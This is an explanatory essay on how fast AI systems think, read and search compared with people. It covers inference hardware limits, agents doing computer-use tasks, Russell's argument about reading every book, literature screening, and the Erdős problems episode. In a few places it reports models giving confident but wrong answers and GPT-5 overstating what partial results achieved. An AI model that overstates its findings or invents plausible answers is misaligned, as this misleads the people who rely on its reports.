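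A faster thinker can also run out of information. Hutter argues that if only the thinker speeds up, it has longer to consider each observation but receives fewer observations per subjective hour. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would wait 27 subjective years for the result of a one-day laboratory test. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Sotala accepts that more thinking can't make up for missing data in fields such as weather forecasting, but argues that people are not necessarily close to the limit of what can be predicted from the data they have. In one forecasting project, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days ahead than the others were about events 100 days ahead.

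### Ten times the speed or ten copies

Sotala's 2012 paper groups the possible advantages of digital minds into four categories: better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Under hardware, he separates serial from parallel power. A mind with 10% more serial speed gains more than a month of thinking time each year. He puts copying, which Gubrud also counted as an advantage, under co-operation.

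Suppose a mathematician is working on a proof with 1,000 steps, each of which takes an hour and depends on the step before. A copy of her running ten times as fast would finish in 100 hours instead of 1,000. Ten copies running at normal speed would still need 1,000 hours, because only one could work at a time. If an office has 1,000 unrelated forms to process, each of which takes an hour, one clerk working ten times as fast would finish in 100 hours, and so would ten clerks working at normal speed.

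Most work falls somewhere in between. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives the speed-up from n processors as

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

where f is the fraction of the work that they can share. For the proof f is 0, so ten copies give no speed-up. For the forms f is 1, so ten copies are ten times as fast. If f is 0.9, ten copies are 5.3 times as fast, and even a million copies would be slightly less than ten times as fast.

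Copies can help with a proof if finding each step involves some trial and error. If the mathematician has ten ideas for the next step and needs six minutes to test each one, ten copies can test them all at once and finish the step in six minutes, which would let them keep up with the single fast mathematician.

*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. When the task is to find a fact on the internet, someone working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately will be only slightly faster than one. A group might benefit from its members' different approaches, but a fast mind could try those approaches one after another. The claim seems right for pure thinking, but it fails when the work involves waiting for other people. If every form requires a half-hour phone call, ten clerks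 can make ten calls at once, while the fast clerk has to listen to each person at normal speed.

### How a language model reads and writes

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia researchers, describes two phases in running a language model. In the "prefill" phase, the model processes the user's whole input. All the input tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process many of them together, as with the pile of forms. In the "decode" phase, the model generates its answer one token at a time. This phase resembles the proof, because the model can't compute the hundredth token until it has chosen the ninety-ninth.

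Memory speed usually limits how fast the model writes. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates the limit for a model with seven billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes. An Nvidia A100 chip reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so each token takes about seven milliseconds, and one user can receive at most about 145 tokens a second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle around 10,000 tokens a second, so they are idle nearly all the time.

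Companies use this idle capacity by batching, or generating tokens for many users at once. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to every user's text. This greatly increases throughput but doesn't speed up any individual answer. Large batches make each answer slower, because the chip also has to read every user's stored context and eventually runs out of spare arithmetic capacity.

To increase serial speed, a company can divide the weights among several chips, each of which reads only its share. The chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer of the model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, approximates the time per token as

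time = 8 µs × L × (√N − 1) + W / (N × B)

where L is the number of layers, N is the number of chips, W is the size of the weights and B is the memory bandwidth of each chip. The first term is the delay from communication, which grows as chips are added. The second is the time spent reading memory, which shrinks.

Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, takes up 140 gigabytes. If it all fitted on one Nvidia H100 chip, each token would take about 42 milliseconds, for a speed of 24 tokens a second. The fastest arrangement in Erdil's simple model uses 26 chips. Each token then takes 2.6 milliseconds for communication and 1.6 for memory access, which gives a little over 230 tokens a second, or about ten times the speed for 26 times as many chips. With 100 chips, the speed would fall to about 160 tokens a second because the chips would spend most of their time communicating.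 *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) also gives priority to shorter delays between chips, because the messages are small and frequent.

Larger models generate text more slowly. Erdil estimates a maximum of 966 tokens a second for a model with eight billion weights and 56 for one with GPT-4's rumoured design. As a rule of thumb, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large generates text at half the speed. This matters for Bostrom's idea of running the same mind faster because developers have often improved models by making them larger, which also makes them slower on the same hardware.

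### Speed, cost and current limits

Davies and colleagues calculated how much throughput a company gives up for serial speed. They assumed 128 linked chips running Llama 3 405B, a larger version of the model above, with short inputs.

| How the chips are used | Tokens a second for each user | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible service for one user | 776 | 776 |
| Highest total output | 28 | 337,000 |

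Serving about 12,000 users at once makes each answer 28 times slower than serving one, but the chips produce over 400 times as much text. This gives companies a reason to run their chips closer to the first way than the second. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives typical targets of 50 to 100 milliseconds per token for interactive services, or 10 to 20 tokens a second. At 450 to 900 words a minute, this is faster than most people read.

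Some companies offer faster services. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reports that OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens a second for a coding model it released in February 2026. The model runs on chips from Cerebras, which had run Llama 3.1 70B at 2,000 tokens a second in October 2024. Anthropic also offered a faster mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at six times the normal price.

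Cerebras gets these speeds by keeping the weights in memory on the chip, which is much faster than the separate memory that most AI chips use. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a single chip with separate memory can't run a 70-billion-weight model faster than a few tens of tokens a second at the usual 16 bits per weight. Storing each weight in four bits raises the limit fourfold. With that compression, a recent phone can run an eight-billion-weight model at up to about 19 tokens a second, nearly six times as fast as a person talks.

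Davies and colleagues estimate that systems with current memory can run Llama 3 405B at about 750 tokens a second, and that faster memory could raise this to between 1,500 and 2,800. They think reaching 10,000 tokens a second would require smaller models, shorter inputs or new algorithms. These estimates are theoretical limits that leave out software delays, so real systems will probably be slower.

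For now, running many copies of a model adds far more output than running one copy faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* very roughly estimates worldwide demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Meeting that demand would take 2 million to 40 million copies, each producing 100 tokens a second.

### Thirty times faster than speech, or slower

A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, or 4,500 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the model is thirty times as fast.

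At two billion cycles a second, a chip goes through 20 million cycles for every token. A person speaks about 3.3 tokens a second, which gives a neuron time to fire about 60 times per token. By the earlier formula, the machine's ten-million-fold advantage in component speed shrinks to a 30-fold advantage in producing tokens (10,000,000 × 60 ÷ 20,000,000). Speaking isn't the same as thinking, and the chip does a huge amount of work in parallel during each cycle, but the calculation shows how much smaller the advantage can be when measured in language produced.

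Chain of thought can eliminate a model's remaining speed advantage. If a model generates 50 tokens for each token of the final answer, its answer speed drops from 4,500 words a minute to 90, which is slower than speech. A 150-word reply would take 100 seconds, and almost all of that time would pass before the first word appeared.

That would be too slow for conversation. For written work, comparing the model with human speech understates its relative speed, because people also think before they write. A lawyer who takes an hour over a 500-word opinion writes about eight words a minute. The model would take less than six minutes, or about 33 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second.

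### Tasks that take machines longer

AI agents are most clearly slower than people at computer use, where an agent looks at the screen, clicks and types as a person would. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that agents can need tens of minutes for tasks that people finish in a few minutes. The agents spend most of that time on calls to a language model, which plans each action and checks the result. A late step can take three times as long as an early one, probably because the model has a longer history to process. Even the best of the 16 agents tested took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

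Other tests show similar waste. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. *OSExpert* (2026) reports that agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts, partly because they replanned whenever the screen changed and kept retrying failed steps. Some of the agents in that test were from 2025 and almost never succeeded, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

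*ComponentBench* (August 2026) tests newer models on individual parts of an interface. The fastest set-up, which used GPT-5.4 mini, took 3.7 times as long as a person. The slowest, which used GPT-5 mini, took 21.5 times as long, averaging 71.8 seconds per completed task, which implies that a person took little more than three seconds. The fastest set-up worked from screenshots with labels on the buttons. Agents using this method typically took no more steps than people, so most of the remaining delay must come from the time each step takes.

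In *OS-Omni* (2026), people averaged 201 seconds and 68 steps per task, or about three seconds a step. To keep that pace, a model writing 100 tokens a second could write only 300 tokens of planning per step, even if it read the screen instantly. At 1,000 tokens a second it could write 3,000, so faster chips should help a great deal, but they wouldn't make the applications respond any sooner. People took longer over the Android tasks than the macOS tasks, despite needing only half as many steps, and *OS-Omni* attributes such differences partly to slow feedback and the time apps take to open.

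Models from 2026 are probably faster than people at some computer tasks that take a person hours, although the models in *ComponentBench* were still slower at tasks that take a person a few seconds. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) groups its tasks by the time a person would need: less than 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, or more than two hours. When it came out in June, 44% of the tasks in the shortest group were still hard for agents. GPT-6 Astra averages about 40 minutes per task on this benchmark. That is longer than a person needs for any task in the shortest group, but at most a third of what a person needs for any task in the longest. This doesn't prove that Astra is faster at the longest tasks, because the average doesn't show how long it spent on each group and the human times are estimates.

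## Reading everything ever written

A machine that reads much faster than people could know more than any of them, even if it understood each page no better than they do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made this argument in an interview in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Russell said that as soon as machines can read, they can read basically all the books in the world, whereas no human can read even a tiny fraction of them. He concluded that an AGI past "kindergarten reading level" would know much more than any human and would "shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done".

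Russell gave this as a reason machines and people will probably never be comparable. It is a special case of the uneven-skills argument, since a machine that had only just reached a child's level of comprehension would already have read far more than people have. He expected early AGI systems to be "very spiky", with some abilities far above human level and others stunted.

The idea is older than the interview. According to the jacket of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), computers will have read all the world's literature by about 2030. In *How to Make a Mind*, Kurzweil (2013) wrote that machines would ultimately master all the knowledge on the Web, which he considered essentially all the knowledge of our civilization. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) said that machines couldn't yet read with understanding, but that very soon after they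 could, they would have read everything humans had ever written.

In that talk, Russell expected machines to make better decisions than people because they would have more information from reading and would also look further ahead, as programs already did in the game of Go. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, again combines the two abilities, which he thinks "lead inevitably to better real-world decisions". His remark to Ford is bolder because it seems to derive superhuman achievement from reading alone.

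### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the machine understands what it reads, reads far faster than people, and keeps what it has read in a form it can combine.

Russell considered understanding the hard part, and in Ford's interview he called it one of the breakthroughs that AGI still needed. His test was whether a machine could read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, writing out the derivations and not just picking answers from a list. A machine that could do this in a principled way should also be able to learn from textbooks on physics, biology and materials science.

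That is a much higher standard than kindergarten reading. Speed doesn't help with a text that the reader can't follow. As Russell said about computing power in an interview with Aventine, "the faster the machine, the faster you get the wrong answer". A five-year-old who got through every book in a university library might learn many animal names but still couldn't balance a chemical equation.

The kindergarten claim is more plausible if easy books teach the machine to read harder ones. Kurzweil described a system that gains about one conceptual level each time it reads the same documents. Ten levels would take about ten readings, which would add little time for a machine that reads quickly.

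The history of science somewhat supports the assumption that a reader can keep and combine knowledge. *Human Compatible* gives the example of LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from two merging black holes in 2015. Its scientists relied on concepts developed over centuries, from mass and acceleration to general relativity. They learned these from books and papers, without access to what Galileo or Newton saw. So a good reader can learn enough from text to build on it. But Russell thought that machines in 2019 were a very long way from such cumulative learning, because they had no effective way to generate new concepts and add them to their existing knowledge.

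### How long the library takes

An adult reads about 240 words of English a minute, so a 100,000-word book takes about seven hours. The same book is about 133,000 tokens for a language model. The chip's arithmetic speed, rather than its memory speed, limits how fast a model reads, so the seven-billion-weight model in *Human-Less LLM Serving* could read around 10,000 tokens a second on a single chip. At that speed it finishes the book in 13 seconds, about 1,900 times as fast as the person.

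In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis (2019) write that more than 100 million books have been published and that 7,000 new medical papers appear each day. The table below assumes that a book has 100,000 words, a paper has 5,000, and both readers read without stopping.

| Material | Words | One person | One chip |
|---|---|---|---|
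| One book | 100,000 | 7 hours | 13 seconds |
| One day's medical papers | 35 million | 101 days | 78 minutes |
| 100 million books | 10 trillion | 79,000 years | 42 years |

By the time a doctor had read one day's medical papers, another 700,000 would have appeared. A single chip could read each day's new medical papers and be idle for most of the day.

One chip would take 42 years to read the library's 100 million books, or 55 years if there are 130 million. But the work is easy to divide, because each chip can read different books. About 74,000 chips could read 100 million books in five hours, at a combined rate of 740 million tokens a second. That rate is within Epoch AI's very rough range for worldwide demand. Existing hardware could plausibly do this, though it would be an enormous undertaking.

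A larger model would take longer, because the arithmetic for each token is proportional to the number of weights. Llama 3 405B would need 58 times as much arithmetic as the small model, so the same 74,000 chips would take about 12 days. Each token also takes longer to process in a long text, because the standard design compares it with all the earlier ones, so 13 seconds for a whole book is optimistic. Even with these delays, Russell's "very soon afterwards" is still reasonable. Scanning the books that exist only on paper, and getting permission to use them, could easily take longer than reading them.

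### Could machines read in 2019?

Marcus and Davis accepted much of Russell's reasoning. They thought that computers that could read as well as PhD students and had Google's computing power would revolutionise science. But they objected that no such computer was near. They wrote that six decades into the history of AI, "computers are still functionally illiterate".

The main example comes from *Farmer Boy*, a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder. A boy, Almanzo, asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook, meaning a wallet. Mr. Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket, shouts that he has, and counts the money twice. Wilder doesn't say why he slapped his pocket or whether he already knew the wallet was missing, but a good reader can tell. To work this out, the reader has to know that people keep wallets in their pockets, can drop one without noticing, and can feel from the outside whether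 it is still there.

In November 2018, Marcus and Davis gave the story to a leading model on the website of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with four easier questions. The model correctly identified the wallet's owner and the amount of money in it. But it answered "counted the money" when asked what was in the wallet, and it wrongly identified Mr. Thompson as the person who had found it.

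They also tried Talk to Books, a Google program that the news site Quartz had promoted as able to answer any question by reading thousands of books. The program covered 100,000 books, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. It stored their sentences as vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and replied to a question with the 20 sentences whose vectors were most similar. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the 20 replies named Judas. Two did when they changed the wording to "30 coins", and none did when they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out". A child who has read the Harry Potter novels can list the seven Horcruxes, magical objects in the story, but the program couldn't, perhaps because no book in its collection listed them all in one place.

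Marcus and Davis predicted that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would not solve the problem. They argued that it had no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts and no good way to bring in background knowledge. It also did not build what they called a cognitive model, a representation of the people and objects in a story and how they relate. Older programs with hand-written rules handled structure better, but nobody could write down all the knowledge they would need.

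That prediction has failed, at least for short texts. GPT-5, a deep learning system, got full marks for reading and writing in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. Current agents also complete long software tasks from written instructions, which they could hardly do without working out what the instructions require. The Almanzo questions are no longer much of a test, because new models have probably been trained on the chapter that discusses them.

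Training on vast amounts of text seems to have supplied much of the missing background knowledge. Marcus and Davis noted that skilled writers leave out what everybody knows, and that Wilder's story would be dull if she explained where people keep their wallets. But characters in thousands of other stories pull wallets out of their pockets, and a model can learn this pattern by training to predict the next word.

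Russell told Ford that the missing breakthroughs had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines, and he assumed that machines would have to understand text before they could read everything. Language models gained much of their comprehension by reading an enormous amount, although researchers also had to invent network designs that could learn from it. He was probably wrong about the order, but the result is, if anything, more favourable to fast reading than he expected.

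### Reading in training and reading in context

A language model can read a text in two ways. In training, the model predicts each token of the text, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The change lasts, and every copy of the trained model has it. When a user pastes a text into the context window, the weights don't change. The model can use the text while it answers, but loses it when the session ends unless other software saves it and feeds it back.

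Training comes closest to what Russell had in mind. Meta has already trained Llama 3 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 13 trillion in the hypothetical library, although much of the training text came from web pages instead of books. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading alone. It is also harder to split among chips, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. It takes weeks or months, which is still very fast for more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

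However, the model keeps only part of what it reads in training. At about six bytes a word, the 100 million books would take up 60 terabytes, while the weights of Llama 3 405B take up 0.8 terabytes. Good compression might shrink the text tenfold, but it would still be more than seven times the size of the weights. So the model can't store the books word for word, and it tends to keep facts and patterns that recur in many books and lose details that appear only once.

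People forget most of what they read too, but they usually know when they have forgotten. A vet who needs a dose from an obscure paper will look it up, whereas a model that has retained little of the paper may produce a plausible number instead. GPT-5 did poorly on the part of the Hendrycks definition that tests for made-up answers.

By contrast, text in the context window stays available word for word, so the model can quote the dose, but the window is small. A window of a million tokens holds seven and a half books of 100,000 words. If the 74,000 chips read the library this way, they process every book in the five hours, about 1,350 per chip, but each chip can keep only the last seven or so in its window.

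Kurzweil expected that a digital brain could immediately share anything it learned with every other digital brain. This is true of training, because the owner can copy the new weights, but much less true of reading in context. Two copies of a model that have read different books can't simply merge what they know, and have to send each other notes, as people do.

Good notes can make a great difference. GPT-6 Astra did far worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it couldn't keep its reasoning between moves, although the games don't test reading.

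### Combining what the machine has read

Russell imagined an AGI that, when asked what was wrong with a dog, would read everything ever written about canine medicine. The answer might require combining two papers, one about a drug's side effects and another about a breed that breaks the drug down slowly.

Reading every pair of documents together takes far longer than reading each document once. The machine would have to read each book in the library alongside each of the other 100 million, which would take about 100 million times as long. The chips that read the library in five hours would need 57,000 years. Even one day's medical papers form 24 million pairs, which one chip would need about a year to read.

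A sensible system would search for the few documents likely to matter, or summarise, rather than read everything in full. One day's medical papers come to about 47 million tokens, so summaries a fiftieth as long would all fit into a window of a million tokens. But if one detail in fifty survived at random, the chance that two particular details both survived would be one in 2,500. A good summariser does better than chance by keeping what looks important, though it might drop the detail about the slow-metabolising breed if it hasn't seen the paper on side effects.

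A model is also less likely to answer a question correctly when the answer depends on more passages. Suppose a model interprets each relevant passage correctly 98% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and any one mistake makes the answer wrong. It will be right 98% of the time when the answer depends on one passage, 82% with ten, and 36% with fifty. This is why listing all the Horcruxes is harder than answering a question about one of them, even for a reader who can understand every page.

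Longer documents cause a separate problem because they contain more passages that look relevant but aren't. If a model is misled by one irrelevant passage in 10,000, it has a 90% chance of getting through a book of 1,000 such passages without being misled. A million-token window full of books holds about 7,500 of them, and the chance falls to 47%. These rates are invented, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows why the size of a context window is a poor guide to how much a model can understand at once.

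A good test of long-document comprehension therefore has to vary the length of the document and the number of passages separately. Asking a model to find one odd sentence hidden in a long text measures only whether it can pick out that sentence. Kurzweil suggested the harder task of naming the five main themes of *A Tale of Two Cities* from the novel alone, without copying other readers. He said that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could not do it. A present-day model could produce a list at once, but critics have written about the novel for more than 160 years and the model was trained on the work of many of them, so the test would have to use a novel that nobody has reviewed.

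The 10,000-page book in Ngo's exchange with Byrnes shows that fast reading doesn't guarantee good synthesis. At 300 words a page, a person would need 208 hours to read it, or more than five working weeks. An expert given a month to summarize it would run out of time before finishing the book. A model reading 10,000 tokens a second would finish in less than seven minutes and have the rest of the month to think, but the quality of its summary would depend on how it used that time.

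### How much power the reading has given

Watson is the best early evidence for Russell's argument. According to Kurzweil, it had read hundreds of millions of pages, but its language skills were somewhat below those of an educated human. It still beat two former *Jeopardy!* champions because it combined those skills with perfect recall.

Marcus and Davis were less impressed by Watson. Almost 95% of *Jeopardy!* answers are the titles of Wikipedia pages, so winning often only requires finding the right article. Wide reading made Watson superhuman at a game that rewards recall, but helped it much less elsewhere. Years later, IBM still hadn't turned it into a robust virtual assistant.

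Language models have taken this much further. They can answer questions about contract law, organic chemistry and Finnish grammar in the same conversation, and probably no one knows as much about as many subjects. Russell has largely been right about breadth of knowledge. A specialist may still know more about their own subject, especially the parts that appear in only a few documents.

His larger claim, that such a machine would go beyond anything a human has done, has come true much less evenly. The agents in RE-Bench knew a great deal about machine learning, but they didn't stay ahead of the human experts for long. The models that METR tested in November 2026 failed to design a useful AI evaluation, although much of the large literature on the subject is free online. If knowing the literature were enough, this should have been one of the easier tasks.

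A lot of knowledge never gets into books. When Russell was asked at a TED event what a machine might learn from literature, he said that books contain very biased evidence because they are mostly about kings, princes and other elites. Byrnes's concepts about his unusual lidar weren't anywhere on the internet. Kurzweil overestimated the Web when he assumed that it holds essentially all of our knowledge.

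Reading about an activity is also different from being able to do it. Russell told Ford that nobody could train a deep learning system to build factories by showing it billions of earlier examples, because no such data exist. Whoever builds a factory has to make plans and reason about physical obstructions on the site. A model that has read every manual starts ahead of a novice, but it still has to find out what is wrong with the ground where it is building.

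Russell himself gave a good reason not to equate knowledge with power. He said that apes have better short-term memories than people, yet people entirely control their future because people make better decisions in the real world. A machine's greater knowledge might be a similarly narrow advantage. But knowledge, unlike short-term memory, helps with almost every decision, so the comparison probably understates what a well-read machine could do once it was also good at planning.

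For now, fast reading helps most when somebody has already written down the answer but the people who need it don't have time to read it, as often happens in medicine. A machine that reads all 7,000 papers every day could tell a doctor about a promising treatment within hours of its publication. If the paper reported only a result in mice, a trial in patients would still take years.

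## Searching and indexing: finding what matters without reading everything

At 10,000 tokens a second, one chip would need nearly eight days to read a million scientific papers, and it might have to read them again for the next question. An index avoids most of this work. A program reads the collection once and records where everything is, so later searches can go straight to the relevant items.

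### Two kinds of index

The traditional search index is an inverted index, which works like the index at the back of a book. For each word, it lists the documents that contain it. When someone searches for "aspirin" and "migraine", the search engine fetches both lists and keeps the documents that appear in both, without having to open any of the others.

Finding a word in the index takes very little work. If the words are in alphabetical order, the engine can compare the query with the middle one, discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million words and only about 30 for a billion. But each word's list of papers grows with the collection. If one paper in a thousand mentions aspirin, the list for aspirin has 1,000 entries in a collection of a million papers and 100,000 in a collection of a hundred million. Engines save time by starting with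 the rarest word in the query and dividing the lists among many computers.

An inverted index works poorly when the author and the searcher use different words. A search for "heart attack" will miss a paper that mentions only "myocardial infarction". An embedding index can find it, because it stores each passage as a vector and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Google's Talk to Books worked this way.

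Comparing a query with every vector would take a million comparisons for a million passages. The program can instead sort the vectors in advance into 1,000 groups of about 1,000 similar ones. It then compares the query with the centre of each group and with the members of the nearest group, which takes about 2,000 comparisons. For a hundred million passages, 10,000 groups of 10,000 would take about 20,000 comparisons, so a collection a hundred times as large needs only ten times the work. This method can miss a relevant passage in a neighbouring group. Searching several groups finds more of the relevant passages but takes more comparisons.

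### What the machine gains

A machine that reasons about as well as a human expert and can search an index of everything ever published should beat any expert at tasks that depend on finding known facts, such as whether two drugs interact badly or whether somebody has already patented an invention. A human expert knows the literature of one or two fields well, but the machine could search all of them. This claim is weaker than Russell's claim about reading, because the machine doesn't need to remember everything published or do anything original with it.

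People also use search engines, and a doctor and a machine that send the same query to the same index get the same results equally quickly. The machine's advantage therefore has to come from writing the queries and judging the results. It can try fifty wordings while a person types one, and it can read the results much faster.

Judging the results can be most of the work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 papers are relevant to a question, and that a search finds 95% of them (its recall) but also returns 0.1% of the irrelevant papers (its false-positive rate). It will return 95 relevant papers and about 1,000 irrelevant ones. Both error rates seem low, but less than 9% of the results are relevant because the collection contains so many more irrelevant papers than relevant ones.

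A person who spends a minute on each result needs about 18 hours to screen them all. If the machine reads only the abstracts, at 250 words each, it has to process about 365,000 tokens. A small model that reads 10,000 tokens a second would take 37 seconds. A model the size of Llama 3 405B would take about 36 minutes on the same hardware. Either model would save more than 17 hours, provided that it judges the papers as well as the person does.

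### Screening papers for reviews

Systematic reviews are a good test of this because they involve the same kind of screening. To find out whether a treatment works, for example, reviewers search databases for every relevant study, screen the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and extract the data. Many reviews take over a year.

Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested a system called otto-SR on 32,357 citations from five reviews. They treated the original reviewers' decisions, made after reading the full papers, as correct. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extracting data, and much better models are now available.

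| | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers rejected | Data extracted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Graduate-level researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% | 79.7% |

If these rates applied to the example above, otto-SR would keep 92 of the 95 relevant papers that the search returned and 21 of the irrelevant ones. The researchers would take longer and do worse, keeping 78 relevant papers and 19 irrelevant ones.

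It would still need the index. If otto-SR skipped the search and screened all million abstracts, it would keep 97 relevant papers instead of 92, but also about 21,000 irrelevant ones, so a person or another program would have to read about 21,000 papers in full to find five more relevant ones.

In the first version of their paper, Cao and colleagues reported that otto-SR had reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews, in two days, and that this work would traditionally take about 12 work-years. Twelve teams working in parallel could finish the reviews in a little over a year, so the completion time fell by a factor nearer 200. Dividing 12 years by two days gives a factor of over 2,000 because it compares labour with clock time. In the abstract of the revised version, Cao and colleagues leave out the two-day figure and report that two people, whose hours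 also count towards completion time, reviewed every discrepancy.

The results of the 12 reviews are still impressive. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the extra studies may have been newer. In the updated analyses, an effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one, so better searching can change what a doctor reads about a treatment.

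The machine's lead disappears when relevance is harder to define. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), one lead reviewer, a team of four trained assistants and several language models screened the same 1,131 records for a review about the social meaning of gaze. Relevance was hard to judge because a paper can mention eye tracking without addressing social meaning, or address it without using the phrase.

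The reviewer, the team and two runs of GPT-5.4 each recovered 82% to 83% of the 316 papers known to be eligible and kept 42% to 45% of all records. Gemini 3.1 recovered slightly more, 83.9%, but kept 57% of the records and so left more papers to read in full. True recall may be lower for all of them, because nobody checked the full text of papers that the original reviewers had rejected during screening.

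The two GPT-5.4 runs had the same instructions but disagreed on 94 records. Of these, 29 were eligible papers that only one run had kept. This disagreement makes the method hard to reproduce, but combining the two runs would be a quick way to improve it. If the reviewers had kept every paper that either run kept, they would have recovered about 275 of the 316, or 87%, and would have had fewer than 50 extra papers to read. A second human team could probably help in the same way, but it would take days of work.

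Other tests also give mixed results. *PARIS* (2026) cites a comparison of 18 language models on three reviews, in which the models saved one reviewer between 33% and 93% of the work, depending strongly on how the researchers worded the criteria. It also cites a test in which GPT-4 seemed to match people on some tasks until the researchers corrected for chance and for the rarity of relevant papers. This correction matters because, in the example with a million papers, a program that rejected everything would be 99.99% accurate.

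### Hunting for one fact on the web

Many everyday searches need only one fact, unlike a review, which needs every relevant paper. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested single-fact searches with questions about Korea that are hard to answer but easy to check. One question starts from a poem in a 2018 mock exam and asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in the same poet's tenth collection. To answer it, the searcher has to find the exam, the poem, the poet, the right book and its table of contents.

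Four native Korean speakers attempted 60 of the questions, with 30 minutes per question. They could use search engines but not language models. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each question and could make up to ten searches.

| Outcome | People | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 26 |
| Wrong | 7 | 24 |
| No answer | 44 | 10 |

GPT-5.5 found almost three times as many answers as the humans did, even though half the questions came from a set that Lee and colleagues had selected because other models failed on them. On the 30 human-written questions, it answered 15 and the humans answered one. The humans searched the same web, so they lost because they couldn't search it well enough in half an hour. They spent 22 hours in total on questions they failed to answer.

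GPT-5.5's answers were no more reliable than people's. The model was right in 26 of its 50 answers (52%), and people were right in 9 of their 16 (56%). People mostly knew when they had failed, while the model often returned a plausible but wrong answer. For a lawyer looking for a precedent, 24 wrong answers might be worse than 44 blanks, unless the answers are quick to check.

Many of the models' mistakes came after they had found useful evidence. In one question, the answer was a K-pop group that satisfied several conditions. The model searched for each condition separately, never checked them all against the same list of groups, and named a group that failed one of them. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 searches when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right. When Lee and colleagues doubled the limit to 20 searches for two weaker models, the models' scores changed by −1 and +4 percentage points. More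 searching seems to help very little if the model loses track of what it has found.

### The Erdős problems

The most famous and most misreported test of AI literature search involved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He published more than 1,500 papers and left a huge number of problems in scattered places. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems on the site were open.

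That month, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to look for existing solutions. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew as people repeated it. Mark Sellke, one of the researchers, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

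Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers, and credit for the solutions belonged to the people who wrote them. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Bloom also said the model's ability to search the literature was already impressive and didn't need exaggerating.

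The search was harder than some critics suggested, as Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) show in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Olson (2025), for example, wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of each problem and asked it to look for a solution even though the problem was labelled open. It found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. The references were generally accurate, although GPT-5 sometimes exaggerated how much a partial result achieved.

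Mathematicians had missed these papers for several reasons. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, too many for anyone to check by hand. The solution to problem 1043 is in a side comment between two theorems, and most of the argument is in another paper, written in German. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a result about a slightly different question and added, unprompted, the short argument that connects the two.

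Problem 515 best shows the limits of searching by word. The paper that solves it proves a more general theorem about a different class of functions, and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. A reader has to notice that the logarithm of the absolute value of each function in the problem belongs to that class. Searching an inverted index can't reveal that connection, and searching an embedding index might not either. GPT-5 had to understand the mathematics as well as find the paper.

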